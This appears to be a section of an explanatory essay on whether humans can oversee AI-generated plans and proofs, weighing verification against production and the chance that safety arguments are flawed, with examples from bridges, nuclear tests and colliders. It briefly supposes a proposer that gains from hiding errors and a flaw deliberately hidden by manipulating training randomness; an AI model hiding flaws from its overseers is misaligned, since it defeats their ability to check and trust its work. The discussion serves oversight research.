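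### Solving without understanding

People can check a proof and still not know why the result is true. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a new graduate student working through a difficult manuscript until every step seemed to hold. When Fortnow's supervisor then asked for the intuition behind the proof, Fortnow could not give any.

In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that AI could make this normal. Their declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), accepts that AI can now solve major problems, but treats solving problems as only a proxy for understanding. In the past, the solution to a famous problem was a reliable sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then spent years simplifying until students could learn them. The medallists fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false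 answers could destroy this process.

Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind disagrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Nguyen accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but points out that ideas of what counts as understanding or proof have changed before. For example, the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages that no single mathematician can fully absorb.

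An overseer may not need to settle this dispute. A checked proof is enough if a decision depends only on whether a theorem is true, but the lost understanding matters if someone will have to adapt the plan when conditions change, as with a bridge in use for a century.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Machine-checked proofs are usually much easier to judge than to produce. If the same were true of most plans, people could oversee AI systems more capable than themselves. Jan Leike, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that judging is easier than producing in many fields. The examples include sport, where spectators can tell who is winning, and smartphones, which are far easier to compare than to build.

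Leike also uses data from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Writing a paper takes more than 1,000 hours and reviewing it takes about 12 in total, yet separate committees agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. This agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds, because committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would have agreed on 62.5% of decisions, and because two committees can agree and both be wrong.

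John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, objects that people get the impression that checking work is easier than producing it from problems where checking happens to be easy. Anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Reviewing a paper also seems easy partly because nobody expects reviewers to catch every error.

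Leike's supporters can reply that an overseer does not have to judge every possible program. If it is not obvious that a program will stop, the overseer can reject it and ask for a simpler one. A second AI system can also look for flaws, and Leike argues in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a bug is much easier to confirm than to find. But confirming one bug does not show that there are no others.

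The two positions are closer than they look, because Leike accepts important exceptions. Someone may deliberately hide a flaw, for example by manipulating the random numbers used to train an AI system. Judging is also harder without feedback from the real world. If a program might be too dangerous to run, writing a new one could be easier than finding a flaw hidden in the old one.

Which of them is right depends on the property being checked, and a single plan can have properties of both kinds. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, Wei notes that a website like Instagram takes a team years to write, but people can quickly check that it works. Checking that no attacker can break into it is much harder.

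| Leike is more likely to be right when | Wentworth is more likely to be right when |
|---|---|
| One observation or a checked proof settles the question | The plan must work in every circumstance |
| Any errors are accidental | The proposer gains from hiding errors |
| People can test the result before relying on it | The first real test is the use itself |
| The overseer can tolerate a few missed errors | One missed error could be a disaster |

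The road authority can easily check the number of cables in the new bridge, but the claim that the deck will stay steady in every wind is much harder to check. The authority could ask for a design whose safety is easier to demonstrate, such as one with spare dampers. A proof could also cover every wind speed at once, but only for wind as the equations describe it.

### A valid argument and a wrong model

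The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940. An early plan had a deep, stiff deck and an estimated cost of $11 million. The engineer Leon Moisseiff proposed a much slimmer deck, with girders only 2.4 metres deep, which saved millions. The designers had allowed for the steady sideways push of winds far stronger than any the bridge ever met. On 7 November, in a wind of about 40 miles per hour, the deck began to twist. The twisting changed the airflow in a way that twisted the deck further, until it broke apart and fell into the water.

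The calculations of the wind's steady push could be correct and still leave out this effect. Past cases would have helped more than a better proof. Wind had destroyed several suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, including one at Wheeling, Virginia, in 1854. The deck of the Wheeling bridge had also twisted. Engineers in the 1930s paid little attention to these failures.

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb could make the nitrogen in the air fuse and set fire to the whole atmosphere. There were no past cases to learn from, and a small trial could not have contained the harm. Hans Bethe soon calculated that it would not happen, and Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They found that even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about the reactions, heated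 air would lose energy faster than fusion could supply it.

"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" (1946) correctly concluded that nuclear bombs were unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. But it also said that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and it called for more work, even though several bombs had already exploded.

In 1954, Los Alamos, the laboratory that had produced the 1946 report, got a different calculation badly wrong. According to *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008), the laboratory's designers expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT, but it released 15. They understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout spread over parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and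 one fisherman died.

The atmosphere calculation deserved more trust than the Castle Bravo prediction because it used pessimistic assumptions, while the prediction was a best estimate. However, pessimistic assumptions about known reactions do not protect against a reaction that nobody has considered.

### The chance of a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues point out that a calculated risk applies only if the argument behind it is sound. The overall chance of harm has two parts:

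P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of disaster is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flawed argument then adds a risk of one in a million. This brings the total to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

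Almost all of this risk comes from the possible flaw, so a more precise calculation would hardly help. If the report had claimed a risk of one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes a similar criticism of a physicist who spoke of collider risks below 1 in 10⁴⁰, a figure that requires more confidence in an argument than anyone can have.

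An argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations:

| Part | How it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The general science is wrong or incomplete | Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, before anyone knew about radioactive heating |
| Model | The description of this case omits something important | The designers of Castle Bravo left out lithium-7 |
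| Calculation | Someone makes a mistake in the sums or the software | NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another expected metric |

Ord and colleagues write the chance that an argument is sound as P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C), where T means that the theory is adequate, M that the model is adequate, and C that the calculations are correct. A proof checker can raise only P(C). If the three probabilities for the wind argument were 99%, 95% and 98%, the chance of a flaw would be 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or 7.8%. Having a computer check every calculation would raise the third probability to 100%, but would lower the chance of a flaw only to 6.0%.

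That small improvement could still change the decision. Suppose the bridge has a 40% chance of failure if the argument is flawed, the rate assumed earlier for computer-optimised designs, and almost no chance if it is sound. The overall chance of failure is then 3.1% without the computer check and 2.4% with it. Both are far below the 22% limit for a failure that costs £500 million. But if a failure would cost £10 billion, the limit falls to 3%, and the authority should approve the bridge only after the check.

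### Estimating how often arguments fail

Retractions give a minimum for how often published arguments fail. Ord and colleagues cite a 2007 study of a large database of medical research, which found that journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. The study estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but many serious errors never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of flaws is probably higher.

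An overseer can also count the steps in an argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists considered whether it might create "strange matter" that would consume the Earth. They estimated the risk at less than 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake would be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk.

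That safety case turned out to contain a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that planets and stars had survived similar collisions for billions of years. But observers can exist only where their own planet has survived, so they would see much the same evidence even if such disasters were common. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. They estimated the risk of such a disaster at below one in a trillion per year after correcting for the flaw, so the safety case's conclusion still held.

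For AI-written plans, developers could measure the rate of flaws more directly by translating a sample of an AI system's ordinary written arguments into a formal language like Lean and counting how many fail. This would cover mistakes in reasoning and calculation but not poor physical models, which Tacoma Narrows and Castle Bravo suggest are the greater danger for physical plans.

The chance of harm if the argument is unsound is harder still to estimate. Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable limit for the Large Hadron Collider. A disaster there would have killed 6.5 billion people. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and a disaster happens must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw were only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good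 basis for such a low figure and concluded that the safety report should not settle whether the collider was safe.

Ord and colleagues address the objection that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil is harmless. They answer that there is no plausible way for a pencil to destroy the world, so dropping it seems no more dangerous than not dropping it. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) considers the same objection to giving weight to small chances of enormous disasters, and replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Neither reply provides a number for overseers to use, so they should ask for a specific way in which the plan could cause the disaster before giving the possibility much weight.

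Ord and colleagues could be mistaken too. But even if there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, the combined estimate is about one in 10 million, a hundred times the original.

### When harm can't be undone

When a failure would be minor and reversible, an overseer can accept a good argument, watch what happens and correct the plan. That doesn't work if the harm is permanent, because it can't be undone once the mistake is discovered. Refusing a plan usually leaves the option of approving it later, though the delay may also do harm. Plans that could cause permanent harm should therefore meet a higher standard of approval, and that standard should cover the chance that the argument is flawed as well as the calculated risk.

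A single argument may never meet that standard. If the public will accept no more than a one in a million chance of a permanent disaster, and a flawed argument would mean a 10% chance of one, then the chance of a flaw can be no more than 1 in 100,000. The adjusted retraction rates suggest that flaws are at least a hundred times more common than this, even in published research.

Several independent arguments can provide confidence that a single argument cannot. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The main safety argument about black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three such layers. Physicists expected any black holes to evaporate. If that was wrong, black holes stable enough to be dangerous should also have kept their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have produced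 such charged black holes without harm. Even if both expectations were wrong, the long lives of dense stars showed that the black holes would consume the Earth too slowly to matter. CIRG's advice to combine encryption schemes with different mathematical foundations follows the same principle.

The gain disappears if the arguments share a weakness, as the ten simulations did when they all used the same model of turbulence. A second proof based on the AI system's equations would therefore add little to the case for the bridge, even if a computer had checked every line.
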